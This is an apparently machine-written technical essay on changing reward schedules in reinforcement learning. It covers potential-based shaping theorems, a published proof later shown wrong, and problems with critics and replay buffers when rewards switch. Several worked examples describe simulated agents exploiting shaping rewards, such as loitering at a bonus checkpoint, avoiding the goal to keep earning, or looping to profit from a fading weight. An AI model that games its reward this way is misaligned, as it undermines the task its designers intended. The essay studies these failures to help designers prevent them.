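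*Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) considers goals that depend on how an agent divides its time, such as exploring a building evenly or imitating an expert's habits. It shows that for some of these goals, there is no fixed reward whose best policies are exactly the policies that meet the goal. This is because every fixed reward has at least one deterministic policy among its best, while some of these goals require randomness.

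Suppose an agent should spend half its time in each of two rooms. A fixed reward pays *a* per step in the left room and *b* per step in the right one. If the agent spends a share p of its time on the left, its average reward is

p × a + (1 − p) × b

If *a* is larger, the agent should always stay on the left, and if *b* is larger, it should always stay on the right. If *a* and *b* are equal, every way of dividing its time earns the same reward. So the even split is optimal only when staying in one room forever is optimal too.

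If the reward always favors the room that the agent has visited less so far, with ties going to the left, and the agent learns the best response at every stage, it spends stage 1 on the left, stage 2 on the right, stage 3 on the left, and so on. The left room's share of the total time is 100% after one stage, 67% after three and 50.5% after 99. The changing reward thus produces, on average, a nearly even split between the rooms, which no fixed reward for the rooms could single out.

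(The payments have to depend on the room alone. If the reward could pay for crossing from one room to the other, constant crossing would be the best policy and would split the time evenly. A stricter goal brings the difficulty back. If the agent must also stay and cross equally often in each room, it has to act randomly, and no fixed reward makes a random policy better than every deterministic one.)

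The general algorithm of Zahavy and colleagues does the same thing. In each round, one part sets a reward based on where the agent has spent its time so far, and another trains the agent on that reward. They prove that the average of the policies approaches the goal. With suitable choices for both parts, the error bound after K rounds is proportional to 1/√K, so halving it takes four times as many rounds.

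The proof's guarantee applies only to the average over training, not to the last policy. In the two-room example, every policy during training stays in a single room. A designer who stops after stage 100 and keeps only the latest network has an agent that never leaves the right-hand room, which is as far from an even split as possible. By the definitions above, this is an inherited failure, because a constant reward for the right-hand room would also produce it. To get the even split, the designer has to save the earlier policies and pick one at random each time, or combine them into a single randomised policy.

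An average over many attempts can hide failures in individual attempts. *The Importance of Non-Markovianity in Maximum State Entropy Exploration* (Mutti, De Santi and Restelli, 2022) describes an agent that starts between two rooms with just enough steps to tour both. If the agent cannot remember where it has been, the best it can do is choose a room at random each time it is in the middle. If both rooms are equally likely, it will tour the same room twice in half of its attempts, even though its visits are even over many attempts. An agent with a memory would tour one room and then the other.

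The gap between the average and the last policy also appears in practice. In *ReLOAD*, Moskovitz, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2023) trained a simulated figure to walk while keeping its height below a limit. The standard method subtracts a penalty from the reward and adjusts the penalty's weight during training. The weight rises while the figure is too tall. By the time the figure has learned to lie down, the weight is higher than necessary, so it falls until the figure gets up again. Training looked stable when averaged over several runs, but within a single run the figure alternated between walking normally and lying on the ground, and it often finished doing one or the other.

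Finding the ideal penalty weight and holding it constant would not generally solve this. Moskovitz and colleagues call the belief that it would the scalarization fallacy. The right solution may be a random mixture, and at the ideal weight the agent has no reason to prefer that mixture to the deterministic policies in it, just as it has no reason to prefer an even split between two rooms with equal reward. Moskovitz and colleagues instead damp the swings by updating with twice the current gradient (the direction in which a small change improves the score) minus the previous one. They prove that both the penalty weight and the policy need this damping. *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023) reports experiments in which swings in one existing method left the last policy in breach of its constraint, while two damped methods met the constraint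 at the end.

The changing penalty causes the swings, so the final policy depends on when training happens to stop. But a constant light penalty would presumably leave the figure walking normally, and a constant heavy one would leave it lying down. The expressivity results therefore don't provide a final policy that only a schedule could create. They matter more when behaviour during training has consequences, as with a robot that learns while it works, because the whole sequence of policies then affects the world.

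### Two routes to a goal

A harder case for the definition is one where only the schedule works. Suppose a delivery robot has to reach a front door. It can take a path around the garden or go through a flower bed, and both routes are equally long. The robot gets a task reward of 1 for reaching the door, which ends the attempt, and no penalty for damaging the flowers. To help the robot, the designer adds a bonus of w for each step it spends at a checkpoint, which is in the flower bed.

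A robot acting at random reaches the checkpoint once in 1,000 attempts, and from there it reaches the door one time in 1,000. It also reaches the door by the garden path once in a million attempts. The designer can run at most 20,000 attempts in each training run. If the robot is trained on the task reward alone, about 96% of runs will contain no success.

With a constant bonus of 0.05, the robot finds the checkpoint about 20 times by chance and learns to go there, but then it stays. At a discount factor of 0.99, staying at the checkpoint indefinitely is worth 0.05 ÷ 0.01 = 5, while walking the ten steps to the door is worth 0.99⁹, or about 0.91.

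The designer therefore gives the bonus for the first 10,000 attempts and removes it for the rest. The robot now goes to the checkpoint at the start of every attempt. If its behaviour there is still random enough, it will reach the door by chance about ten times and can learn to go directly to the door. It ends up delivering parcels through the flower bed. Using either the task reward or the dense reward throughout would not have produced this behaviour within the same training budget.

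The schedule probably didn't cause the damage, because a small constant bonus would probably lead the robot to destroy the flowers too. With a constant bonus of 0.005, staying at the checkpoint is worth only 0.5, so walking on is better. The bonus still draws the robot to the checkpoint early in training, when it gets no other reward, and from there it can discover the door. Walking on is better for any constant bonus below about 0.0091, but a designer who tested only 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05 would see the robot loiter every time and wrongly blame the schedule for the damage.

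The conclusion changes if the robot learns too slowly from small bonuses. Suppose the scores are so noisy that it cannot learn from a bonus below 0.02 in 20,000 attempts. Then no fixed mixture gets it to the door in time, and the damage strictly meets the definition of a failure made by the schedule. But by the same test, the schedule also made every successful delivery. A schedule that makes an agent capable will also be the first to reveal any harm a capable agent does, and it would be odd to blame the schedule for all of that harm.

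One way to separate the two effects is to count damage only among robots that reach the door. With far more training on the task reward alone, about half of the robots would first reach the door through the flower bed and half by the garden path, because they are equally likely to find either route. With the schedule, nearly all of them go through the flower bed. The schedule therefore accounts for the rise from half to nearly all, and that rise depends on where the designer put the checkpoint. The damage that half the robots would do without the schedule comes from a task reward that ignores flowers. If the task reward did penalise the damage, the outcome would depend on whether habits learned from the early reward persist after that reward is removed.

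This is a toy calculation, but in practice too, agents with similar scores can behave differently because they were trained differently. *Optimal Stopping for Sequential Bayesian Experimental Design* (2025) trained programs to choose a series of experiments and decide when to stop. It compared ordinary training with a curriculum that kept the series longer early in training. When each extra experiment carried a larger penalty, ordinary training led to earlier stopping and the curriculum to later stopping, with similar final rewards. Neither habit was a failure, but a designer who looked only at the final reward would have missed the difference.

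### The control experiments

The definition requires four kinds of control. If the failure also occurs in any of them, some feature of the schedule was not needed to produce it.

| Control | What the failure's appearance would show |
|---|---|
| Train on fixed mixtures, including ones with very small shaping weights | The reward did not have to change |
| Use the same rewards in reversed or shuffled order | The original order was not needed |
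| Freeze the shaping weight midway and continue training | The later changes were not needed |
| Train a fresh learner on the final reward alone | The final reward is enough by itself |

To find out whether a schedule caused a failure, a designer has to look for that failure under all the fixed mixtures of the rewards, including those that perform badly. Comparing the schedule with only the best-performing mixture is enough to judge whether the schedule was worth the trouble. Since the relevant range of weights may be narrow and close to zero, it makes sense to double the weight at each step (0.001, 0.002, 0.004 and so on) instead of spacing the weights evenly.

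Detecting an occasional failure also takes enough runs. If a fixed mixture causes a failure in 30% of runs, there is about a one-in-three chance that three runs will include no failures, and about a 3% chance that ten runs will include none. If it causes the failure in 5% of runs, a designer needs 59 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Zhao and colleagues, like Bajaj and colleagues, used one to three runs, which may be enough to detect a large gain in performance but cannot rule out an occasional failure.

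Reversing the order of the rewards also changes which one comes last, which complicates what otherwise looks like the cleanest test of path dependence. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) shows why this matters, in an experiment that varied the difficulty of logic problems and kept the type of reward the same. Models stayed better at whichever difficulty they trained on last, hard or easy. The paper's explanation is that no later updates overwrite the last ones. A reversed reward schedule should therefore end with a further period on the task reward, so that the learners trained in each order finish on the same reward.

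A shuffled order is also a useful control, because the reversed order may be unusually bad. *Reinforcement Learning in Super Mario Bros* (2026) trained learners on the game's first level with its six segments in different orders. The win rate was 94.7% in the original order, 48.5% in reverse and 89.0% on average over ten random orders. The original order therefore beat the reverse by 46 points but the random average by fewer than six. The reversed runs also varied widely, and four of the ten ended with a win rate below 10%. *When Do Curricula Work?* (2020), which studied learning from labelled examples, used both controls and found that easy-first, hard-first and random orders performed almost equally well under standard conditions. Easy-first training had a clear advantage when training time was short or the data were noisy. None of these experiments changed the reward, so they can guide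 the design of controls but provide little evidence about how reward schedules behave.

Freezing the weight midway takes little extra work if the designer has saved a copy of the network, and the fixed run of Zhao and colleagues effectively served as such a control. Training a fresh learner also takes little extra work, but the result can easily mislead. If the learner never learns the task, as with the delivery robot, the absence of the failure only means that it was incapable. The designer then has to make it capable by some other means, such as longer training or starting some attempts close to the goal, before its behaviour is much evidence about the final reward.

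Bahrpeyma's August 2026 survey of dynamic shaping recommends an overlapping set of comparisons: a learner without shaping, the best available fixed potential, and the proposed method with its adaptation frozen. The frozen version is needed because beating an unshaped learner shows only that shaping helps, not that changing it over time does. All the methods should get similar tuning budgets. Bahrpeyma also recommends testing with deliberately misleading guidance and reporting scores on the task reward throughout training, with enough runs to separate an improvement from chance. For safety, the survey adds tests for cycles that earn reward without achieving anything, like the bicycle's.

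This list is mainly meant to show whether a changing reward helps, so it is less complete as a test for failures caused by the schedule. It omits a reversed order and includes only the best fixed potential, whereas a search for failures would need the whole range of mixtures. Bahrpeyma has not checked how many published studies make the recommended comparisons, but proposes an audit to find out. The survey also found no standard benchmark that combines naturally sparse rewards, guidance of adjustable quality, targets that move during training and long tasks. According to the survey, there is little theory on which properties survive a sequence of shaped problems, although such sequences are common in practice.

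Of the experiments described so far, those of Park and colleagues come closest to the full set of controls. They test each reward alone and both orders, and lack only the intermediate mixtures. The switches were abrupt, so the run on dense reward alone also shows what happens if a dense-to-sparse schedule freezes before the switch. But the comparison was designed to find the order that performs best, and a robot that crossed a flower bed to reach its target would still have received full marks.

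## Whether the best policy stays the same when the reward moves

Park and colleagues could keep their dense reward until the end of training because it was potential-based, so it did not change which policy was best. If a schedule used only potential-based rewards, the best policy would be the same at every stage, and bad behaviour at the end could come only from imperfect learning. Computer scientists have proved when a fixed shaping reward leaves the best policy unchanged and, with more conditions, when a changing one does. But the most natural way to fade out a potential-based reward violates those conditions.

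### Why potential-based shaping is safe

A potential Φ assigns a number to each state, usually a higher one to states closer to success. For a move from state s to state s′, potential-based shaping pays

F = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

Ng and colleagues proved that adding this reward leaves the set of best policies unchanged, however badly the designer chooses Φ. The proof adds up the shaping reward over a whole attempt. With three steps, and later rewards discounted as usual, the sum looks like this:

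| Move | Discounted shaping reward |
|---|---|
| s₀ to s₁ | γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀) |
| s₁ to s₂ | γ²Φ(s₂) − γΦ(s₁) |
| s₂ to s₃ | γ³Φ(s₃) − γ²Φ(s₂) |
| Total | γ³Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₀) |

Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. *Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general result for an attempt of T steps, where G is the return without shaping and G′ the return with it:

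G′ = G + γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

The last term is the same for every policy, because the policy doesn't affect where the attempt starts. In a task that never ends, the middle term shrinks to zero as long as γ is below 1 and the potentials are bounded. Shaping then changes every policy's return by the same amount, so the ranking of policies stays the same.

If attempts do end, the middle term remains, and the designer has to remove it by giving every final state a potential of zero. Suppose γ is 1, a robot starts three metres from a door, and its potential is minus its distance from the door. It collects 3 in shaping reward whether it goes straight to the door or wanders around the garden first. If falling into a pond also ends the attempt, the pond must have a potential of zero too, however far it is from the door. Falling in then earns the same 3, so the shaping reward gives the robot no reason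 to prefer the pond. If the designer had set the pond's potential to 5 instead, falling in would earn 8, while reaching the door would earn only 4, including a task reward of 1. Bahrpeyma notes that a potential learned during training won't meet this condition unless the designer imposes it.

Ng and colleagues also proved that, without further assumptions about the environment, any other kind of added reward may change the best policy. Multiplying the whole reward by a positive number is harmless, but it adds nothing to guide the learner. *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024) uses a similar argument to prove a broader theorem. Suppose a shaping reward favours one of two actions by Δ more than any potential could account for. In an environment where the task reward favours the other action by Δ/2, the shaped learner will choose the wrong one.

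The converse means only that no other form of shaping reward is safe in all environments, but designers who make further assumptions can use other forms. *Action-Dependent Optimality-Preserving Reward Shaping* (2025) presents one. According to Bahrpeyma, the method uses the learner's own value estimates to correct an exploration bonus at every step, so that actions that are worse for the task are never preferred. The proof assumes that training settles on a stable policy.

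### Letting the potential change

The early proofs assumed that the potential of a state never changes, a limitation that Devlin and Kudenko (2012), in *Dynamic Potential-Based Reward Shaping*, set out to remove. If Φ(k) is the potential in force at step k, their shaping reward is

F = γΦ(k+1)(s′) − Φ(k)(s)

The learner receives the potential of the new state at the time it arrives. When it leaves that state one step later, it loses the same amount, even if the potential has changed since. The terms therefore cancel as before, and the total is γᵀΦ(T)(s_T) − Φ(0)(s₀).

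The conditions are similar to those for a fixed potential. In a task that never ends, the potentials must stay within fixed bounds. In a task divided into attempts, the potential at the end of each attempt must not depend on what the learner did, and designers normally set it to zero. Lidayan and colleagues point out that Devlin and Kudenko's proof does not cover such tasks, though Bahrpeyma's statement of the theorem includes this condition and so covers them. The task reward and how the environment works must also stay the same, and each potential must be known when the learner acts.

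A timetable set in advance easily meets these conditions. The theorem's guarantee is less clear when the potential depends on the learner itself, for example on its current value estimates. The terms still cancel along any path, but a robot that observes only its own position can no longer tell what reward a move will bring, so "the best policy" has no clear meaning unless the state also includes the learner's internal numbers. Bahrpeyma warns that a guarantee for this enlarged problem doesn't carry over to the original one.

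*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) keeps improving its potential during training, using guidance from a vision language model. It relies on Devlin and Kudenko's result to guarantee that the best policy stays the same. Bahrpeyma lists this guarantee as claimed but not verified. The method also rescores stored experience with its latest potential, and Devlin and Kudenko's theorem doesn't cover how this affects learning.

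### How fading a safe reward can make it unsafe

A designer who wants to fade out a potential-based reward will probably multiply it by a falling weight w(k), as in the general formula for schedules:

w(k) × [γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)]

Bahrpeyma points out that this doesn't inherit Devlin and Kudenko's guarantee. The weight has to be part of the potential, which gives a slightly different reward:

γw(k+1)Φ(s′) − w(k)Φ(s)

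An example shows why the difference matters. An agent goes from state A, which has a potential of 0, to state B, which has a potential of 10, and back. The weight falls from 1.0 to 0.9 to 0.8 on successive steps, and γ is 1.

| Move | Weight times the old shaping reward | Weight built into the potential |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 1.0 × (10 − 0) = 10 | 0.9 × 10 − 1.0 × 0 = 9 |
| B to A | 0.9 × (0 − 10) = −9 | 0.8 × 0 − 0.9 × 10 = −9 |
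| Total | 1 | 0 |

With the simple version, the agent makes a profit of 1 for going nowhere. It receives 10 on arrival in B but pays back only 9, because the weight has fallen in the meantime. Subtracting the second formula from the first shows exactly what the simple version adds to safe shaping:

γ × [w(k) − w(k+1)] × Φ(s′)

This is a bonus for being in high-potential states while the weight is falling. If the weight doesn't change, the bonus is zero.

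At any fixed weight in this example, whether 1.0, 0.9 or 0.8, the loop from A to B and back earns nothing, so it is profitable only because the weight changes. The schedule therefore creates this incentive in the strict sense, which is rare among the examples so far. How much the incentive matters depends on how the weight changes.

If the weight changes only between attempts, the agent can't gain extra reward by going around a loop. The weight is constant within each attempt, so the reward is ordinary potential-based shaping with the potential w × Φ. A designer who changes the weight this way and gives every final state a potential of zero can use the simple formula safely.

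If the weight falls from 1 to 0 during an attempt and never rises, the total profit from looping cannot exceed 10. Each arrival in B earns a bonus of 10 times the latest drop in the weight, and the drops add up to 1. An agent can collect the full 10 by entering B at the start and leaving once the weight has reached 0. If the weight falls by 0.1 per step, moving back and forth between A and B earns only 5 in total, because the agent is in B for only half of the drops.

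When the fade is slow, this extra reward is too small to matter. If the weight falls evenly over a million steps, an agent in B gets an extra 0.00001 per step, or at most 0.001 in an attempt of 100 steps, compared with a task reward of 1. A hard switch in the middle of an attempt is worse, because an agent in B at that moment keeps the whole 10. Each copy of the environment goes through the switch only once, but a program that trains on thousands of copies in parallel could get thousands of misleading examples from it.

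If the weight rises as well as falls, the profit has no upper bound without discounting. Suppose the weight alternates between 1.0 and 0.5. An agent that enters B at 1.0 and leaves at 0.5 gains 10, loses 5 and can then repeat the loop. Discounting makes the total finite, but it can still be large. At γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever is worth about 249, compared with a task reward of 1.

The agent can exploit this only by timing its moves to the weight. While the weight is rising, the extra term becomes a penalty for being in B, so an agent whose movements are unrelated to the weight gains nothing on average. To time its moves, the agent would need to observe the weight or a clock, fall into a matching pattern by chance, or influence the weight through its own behaviour. This isn't a concern when the weight follows a timetable and only falls, but under an adaptive schedule it may go up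 and down, partly in response to the learner's behaviour.

These calculations concern incentives, and none of the experiments described so far tested whether a learner would find such a loop. The incentive also disappears once the weight settles at zero, because both formulas then add nothing to the task reward. Any lasting harm would have to come from behavior the agent learned during the fade.

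### A proof that turned out to be wrong

Potentials are an awkward way to give advice about actions. Suppose an expert wants to encourage the same action in two neighbouring states and gives that action a potential of 1 in both. If the action leads from one state to the other, the shaping reward without discounting is 1 − 1 = 0, so the advice has no effect. It would be much easier to write "+1 for this action" and have a program turn that into a safe potential.

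Harutyunyan, Devlin and colleagues (2015), in *Expressing Arbitrary Reward Functions as Potential-Based Advice*, proposed a way to do this. While the agent learns the task, it also learns a second set of value estimates, Φ(s, a), from the expert's advice with its sign reversed. These estimates serve as a changing potential over states and actions. Once they have settled, the resulting shaping reward equals the expert's advice on average, because the estimates satisfy

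Φ(s, a) = −advice + γ × expected Φ(s′, a′)

and rearranging this gives the advice as the expected difference in potential.

Harutyunyan and colleagues claimed that the method left the best policy unchanged if the potentials started at zero. They tested it on a 20-by-20 grid with the goal in the bottom right corner and advice that favoured moving right or down. Agents that received the advice as a plain reward got worse over time because they found a loop that kept giving them reward. Agents that used the method learned the task much faster than agents without advice.

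But the two claims are hard to reconcile. If the shaping reward equals the advice on average, the agent in effect maximises the task reward plus the advice, and arbitrary advice can easily change which policy maximises that sum.

Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues (2020), in *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice*, found the error in the proof. When the shaping rewards cancel, they leave minus the potential of the starting point. Harutyunyan and colleagues had used the potential at the beginning of training, which was zero. But an agent choosing an action at step t starts from step t, so the remaining term is −Φ(t)(s, a), where Φ(t) is the current estimate of the potential.

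Because the potential here differs between actions, the agent has to add Φ(t)(s, a) back to its value estimates before choosing, to recover the best action for the task. Potentials over states alone don't require this correction, because they are the same for every action in a state and leave the ranking of actions unchanged.

To demonstrate the failure, Behboudian and colleagues used a grid of only four squares. The agent earned 1 for reaching the goal, and a bad expert paid 1 for moves away from it. The discount factor was 0.3. A short calculation shows how such advice can win. Suppose an agent next to the goal can step in and earn 1, or step away for a payment of 1 and then return for nothing. Stepping back and forth forever is worth

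1 + 0.3² + 0.3⁴ + … ≈ 1.10

so an agent that adds the advice to the task reward prefers never to finish. In the experiment, the original method failed to reach the best policy over 50 runs, and more exploration didn't help. Harutyunyan and colleagues had tested only helpful advice, for which the error did no visible harm.

Adding the correct potential back fixed the proof and the behaviour, but it made the method useless, because even with good advice the corrected agent learned more slowly than an agent with no advice. Behboudian and colleagues attribute this to timing. Good advice makes the potentials more and more negative. The correction uses the latest potential, while the agent's value estimates still reflect the less negative ones from earlier shaping rewards. The correction therefore takes away more than the shaping had given, which discourages the recommended actions.

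Their replacement, called policy invariant explicit shaping, leaves the reward alone. The agent learns its value estimates Q from the task reward and keeps the estimates Φ from the advice separate. When it acts, it chooses the action with the highest value of

Q(s, a) − ξΦ(s, a)

where ξ starts at 1 and falls by the same amount after each attempt until it reaches zero. After that, the advice has no direct effect on the choice of action, and the usual guarantees for learning from a fixed reward apply. Until then, the advice still influences what the agent experiences, and so it influences Q as well.

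On the four-square grid, agents using this method found the best policy even with the bad expert. On the larger grid and a pole-balancing task, good advice helped them learn faster than agents without it. However, Behboudian and colleagues chose how fast to fade the advice after trying several speeds for each kind of expert. On the small grid, they faded bad advice over five attempts and good advice over 50. A designer who doesn't know whether the advice is good would have to guess, and a wrong guess could slow training, although it wouldn't change the best policy.

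The episode also shows that a schedule can change what the agent learns to do even when it has a published guarantee and good test results. Bahrpeyma now lists the original method as having no guarantee. A test with deliberately bad advice would have revealed the problem with little effort.

### Bonuses that run out by themselves

Lidayan and colleagues let the potential depend on everything the agent has observed since training began. They treat learning itself as a decision problem, called a Bayes-adaptive Markov decision process. The agent doesn't know at first which environment it is in, and its state includes its full history as well as its current position. The potential φ of a history can then reflect how much the agent has learned, for example how many rooms of a building it has explored. The shaping reward is still γ times the new potential, minus the old one.

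Lidayan and colleagues study meta-learning, where a program trains a learning algorithm on many tasks. They prove that if the shaping reward has this form, the best learning algorithm under the shaped reward is also best without shaping, and that no other form guarantees this in every case.

They tested the result on a game with two levers, one paying out 10% of the time and the other 90%. The learning algorithm had ten pulls in each game to find and use the better lever. Untrained algorithms tended to switch levers too much, so the researchers tried to encourage persistence by counting the pulls of whichever lever paid out first. When they used this count directly as a reward, the algorithm became so persistent that it kept pulling the bad lever if that one happened to pay out first. When they used the same count as a potential, training was faster than without shaping and still reached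 the best strategy.

For ordinary reinforcement learning, where the result is a policy for a single task, the guarantee is weaker. It requires a potential that never falls during training and has an upper limit. After enough training, any policy that is best under the shaped reward will then be nearly best for the task. Training long enough keeps the shortfall below any limit the designer sets, however small.

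The proof uses the same cancellation. If an attempt begins at training step t and lasts N steps, its shaped return is

G − φ(t) + γᴺφ(t+N)

The policy can influence the shaping part only by raising the final potential during the attempt. Because the potential never falls and has an upper limit, it must eventually almost stop rising. From then on, no policy can gain much by raising it.

In one of their examples, only one of 100 levers gives a reward, and the potential is the number of different levers tried so far. With γ = 0.9, the shaping reward is always 0.9 higher for pulling a new lever than for pulling an old one. Once the agent has tried them all, every pull gets the same shaping reward of −10, which no longer affects its choice. In effect, this is a schedule whose timing isn't fixed in advance, because the extra reward for exploring stops whenever the agent runs out of new levers.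 In the experiment, agents with this bonus tried more levers early on and still learned to pull the right one every time. Agents with a permanent bonus for varied behaviour kept switching between the right lever and the others.

A second test used the car that has to back up one slope to climb the other. All three versions of the shaping reward used the car's distance from the lowest point of the valley:

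- When the distance itself was the reward, the car explored further at first but then learned to avoid the flag, because reaching it would have ended the payments.
- When the distance was an ordinary potential, the best policy stayed the same, but the shaping didn't help the car learn. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that this is because the car had to pay back its gains each time it rolled down.
- When the potential was the greatest distance reached so far, smoothed over time, rolling back cost nothing extra, and the car learned to reach the flag sooner than it did without shaping.

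The guarantee has two limits. First, a designer can't tell from the theorem whether a particular run has been long enough. Second, the derivation uses the same length N for every policy. If attempts can end early, the final term favours some lengths over others even after the potential has stopped rising. With a potential of 10 and γ = 0.99, the final term is about 9.0 for an attempt of 10 steps and about 3.7 for one of 100 steps. Favouring shorter attempts helps the car, because reaching the flag ends the attempt, but it would be harmful in a task where the agent should survive as long as possible.

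### What the theorems leave out

Most of the schedules described earlier fall outside these theorems. The penalties that Freitag and colleagues phased in are not differences in potential, nor are the ratings that Zhao and colleagues faded out in the video-editing experiment, nor many of the rewards that language models now write. In *When LLM Reward Design Fails*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write and revise shaping rewards for small grid puzzles, and they state that these rewards are not guaranteed to leave the best policy unchanged. They note that even a one-off bonus for picking up a key can change which route is best. A bonus given at every step can also make it worthwhile to delay finishing.

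When a theorem does apply, it guarantees that the set of best policies stays the same, but it doesn't determine which of them the learner finds. In the delivery robot example, the route through the flower bed and the path around the garden were equally good by the task reward. A potential that is high at the checkpoint in the flower bed would leave both routes optimal but still lead nearly every robot through the flowers, causing the same damage.

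The theorems also don't predict how much a learner will have learned by the time training stops. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) stresses that the potential affects the speed of learning even though it doesn't change the best policy. Bahrpeyma reports that Gupta and colleagues (2023) found settings in which potential-based shaping made performance substantially worse. A poor potential can send the learner to the wrong states first, and training may end before the learner recovers.

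*Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* (Wiewiora, 2003) explains how this influence works in learners that keep a separate value estimate for each action in each state. Shaping with a fixed potential has the same effect as starting the estimates at Φ(s) instead of zero. The two learners make the same updates, and they behave identically if their choices depend only on the differences between the actions' estimated values. For such a learner, the potential is an initial guess about how good each state is. Experience gradually corrects that guess, so even a fixed potential loses its influence over time without any schedule.

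Learners based on neural networks are less predictable. In theory, adding the same constant to the potential of every state except the final ones doesn't change the best policy, but Bahrpeyma reports that it measurably changed how well shaping worked in experiments with deep networks. One possible reason is that the shift changes the reward at every step. If γ is 0.99, raising the potentials by 10 lowers the reward by 0.1 on each step that doesn't end the attempt. Over a full attempt, this doesn't change how policies rank. But early in training, a network whose estimates start near zero may rate the actions it has already tried below the alternatives. A changing potential raises further problems for critics and replay buffers, which the theorems don't cover.

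Bahrpeyma's survey counted 21 methods that add a changing shaping reward to the task reward. Six of them adjust the shaping according to measured performance, and none of those six has an exact guarantee that the best policy stays the same. One has a weaker formal result, and the other five have no proof of this kind. Six of the methods driven by the learner's accumulated experience, such as its value estimates, do have an exact guarantee. The only method in the survey with a fixed timetable has a weaker formal result.

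Bahrpeyma cautions that this pattern describes the methods in the survey and doesn't prove that a method can't both respond to performance and preserve the best policy. The survey was not a systematic search, and nothing in the theory rules out such a method. But a rule that picks whatever reward improves performance doesn't favor rewards based on a potential unless the designer requires them.

The example with states A and B suggests one way to get both. The designer could use a fixed potential that is zero at the end of every attempt, with a rule that adjusts its weight only between attempts, according to the success rate. Each attempt would then use ordinary potential-based shaping, so the best policy would stay the same for any learner that counts only the current attempt's rewards.

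## What goes wrong at the switch: outdated estimates, old data and lost capacity to learn

A reward schedule can disrupt learning even if the best policy stays the same at every stage. When the reward changes, the critic still predicts returns under the old reward, the replay buffer still holds rewards from before the change, and the network has been trained only to fit the old reward. These problems arise even if every reward in the schedule is sound.

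### A critic that expects too much

Suppose a state was worth 10 under the dense reward and is worth 1 under the task reward. The agent has two actions there and tries each half the time. The good action now earns 2 and the bad one earns 0. Measured against the critic's estimate, the two results look like this:

| Action | Return under the new reward | Compared with a correct estimate of 1 | Compared with an outdated estimate of 10 |
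|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 2 | +1 | −8 |
| Bad | 0 | −1 | −10 |

Both results fall far below the outdated critic's estimate, so every attempt at the good action makes that action less likely. The policy still moves the right way on average, because each attempt at the bad action shifts it toward the good action by a larger amount. With θ now standing for the preference for the good action, the REINFORCE rule changes θ by −4 times the learning rate after an attempt at the good action and by +5 times the learning rate after an attempt at the bad one. The average change is +0.5 times the learning rate, the same as a correct critic gives on every attempt.

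The damage comes from noise. The outdated critic moves the policy the wrong way in about 38% of batches of 10 attempts and about 14% of batches of 100. If each update removes a tenth of the critic's error, the critic's estimate falls below 2 after 21 updates, and good attempts then count in favour of the good action again.

The error does more harm in learners that pick the action with the highest estimate, especially if the critic learns partly from its own predictions. For the delivery robot, standing at the checkpoint was worth 5 under the constant bonus of 0.05. When the bonus disappears, the critic's new target for standing still is 0 + 0.99 × 5 = 4.95, so even a critic that matches its target perfectly lowers its estimate by only 1% per round. The estimate takes 170 rounds to fall below 0.91, the value of walking to the door, and until then the robot keeps standing at the checkpoint.

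Many learners slow this down further, because they compute the targets from a delayed copy of the critic to keep training stable. In the 2024 experiments of Freitag and colleagues, each update moved the copy 0.5% of the way toward the critic, so it took about 138 updates to close half of any gap between them.

GRPO avoids the problem because it has no critic and compares only attempts scored by the current reward. Methods that derive the shaping reward from the critic itself are the most exposed to it, because each change in the critic changes the reward it is learning to predict. Bahrpeyma notes that researchers have analysed this loop for learners that keep a table of values, but that the results don't cover neural networks.

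### Old experience with old rewards

If the program doesn't update the rewards in the replay buffer after a switch, the critic keeps learning the old reward from old steps, and this can last a long time. In one set of mobile-robot experiments by Freitag and colleagues, training lasted a million steps, the buffer had room for all of them, and one version of the learner switched rewards after about 477,000 steps. If the old rewards had been left in place, most of the buffer would have been out of date until about step 954,000.

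A critic trained on such a mixture learns an average of the two rewards, so the hard switch unintentionally becomes gradual. The average varies by state, because new rewards soon dominate in states the agent visits often, while old ones persist in states it has stopped visiting. No fixed mixture of the rewards would match the result, so the schedule itself could in principle cause a failure. This mismatch is temporary, since the buffer eventually discards its oldest steps.

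Freitag and colleagues avoided training on outdated rewards by relabelling old data. They stored two rewards with every step, the base reward for the task alone and the full reward with penalties. Training batches used the base reward before the switch and the full reward afterwards, so the agent could learn about the penalties from experience it had collected before they applied. The same method works for annealing if the program stores the base reward R and the added term F separately and calculates R + wF with the current weight w. It fails if the new reward depends on something that nobody recorded, such as how close a person was standing.

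Freitag and colleagues found that emptying the buffer of old experience at the switch barely changed the results on three test tasks. This comparison doesn't measure how much harm outdated rewards would do, because an empty buffer contains none.

### Three requirements for stored experience

Relabelling is harder when the shaping reward comes from a changing potential, because each reward depends on two potentials. Bahrpeyma separates three requirements that people tend to run together:

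- **Invariance:** the two potentials must be paired as the theorem for changing potentials requires.
- **Faithful reconstruction:** each stored step must carry the shaping reward that the agent actually received.
- **A stationary target:** the critic's target must not drift for reasons unrelated to the critic's own errors.

Suppose an agent goes from state A to state B and back while their potentials are 2 and 5, with no discounting. Later the potentials rise to 4 and 10. The program can score the stored steps in several ways:

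| Scoring method | A to B | B to A | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the original potentials | 5 − 2 = 3 | 2 − 5 = −3 | 0 |
| Update both potentials | 10 − 4 = 6 | 4 − 10 = −6 | 0 |
| Update only the potential on arrival | 10 − 2 = 8 | 4 − 5 = −1 | 7 |

Updating only the arrival potential is a bug, because the stored experience then shows a gain of 7 for staying in place, which the agent never received. Bahrpeyma could not tell from the published description whether the method that learns its potential from a vision language model updates one potential or both.

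Keeping the original potentials preserves invariance and keeps the rewards the agent received. But the buffer then contains the same move with a shaping reward of 3 from one period and 6 from another, so the critic's target shifts as the mix changes. Updating both potentials gives ordinary potential-based shaping at any moment, but it overwrites the rewards the agent received, and the target moves every time the potential changes.

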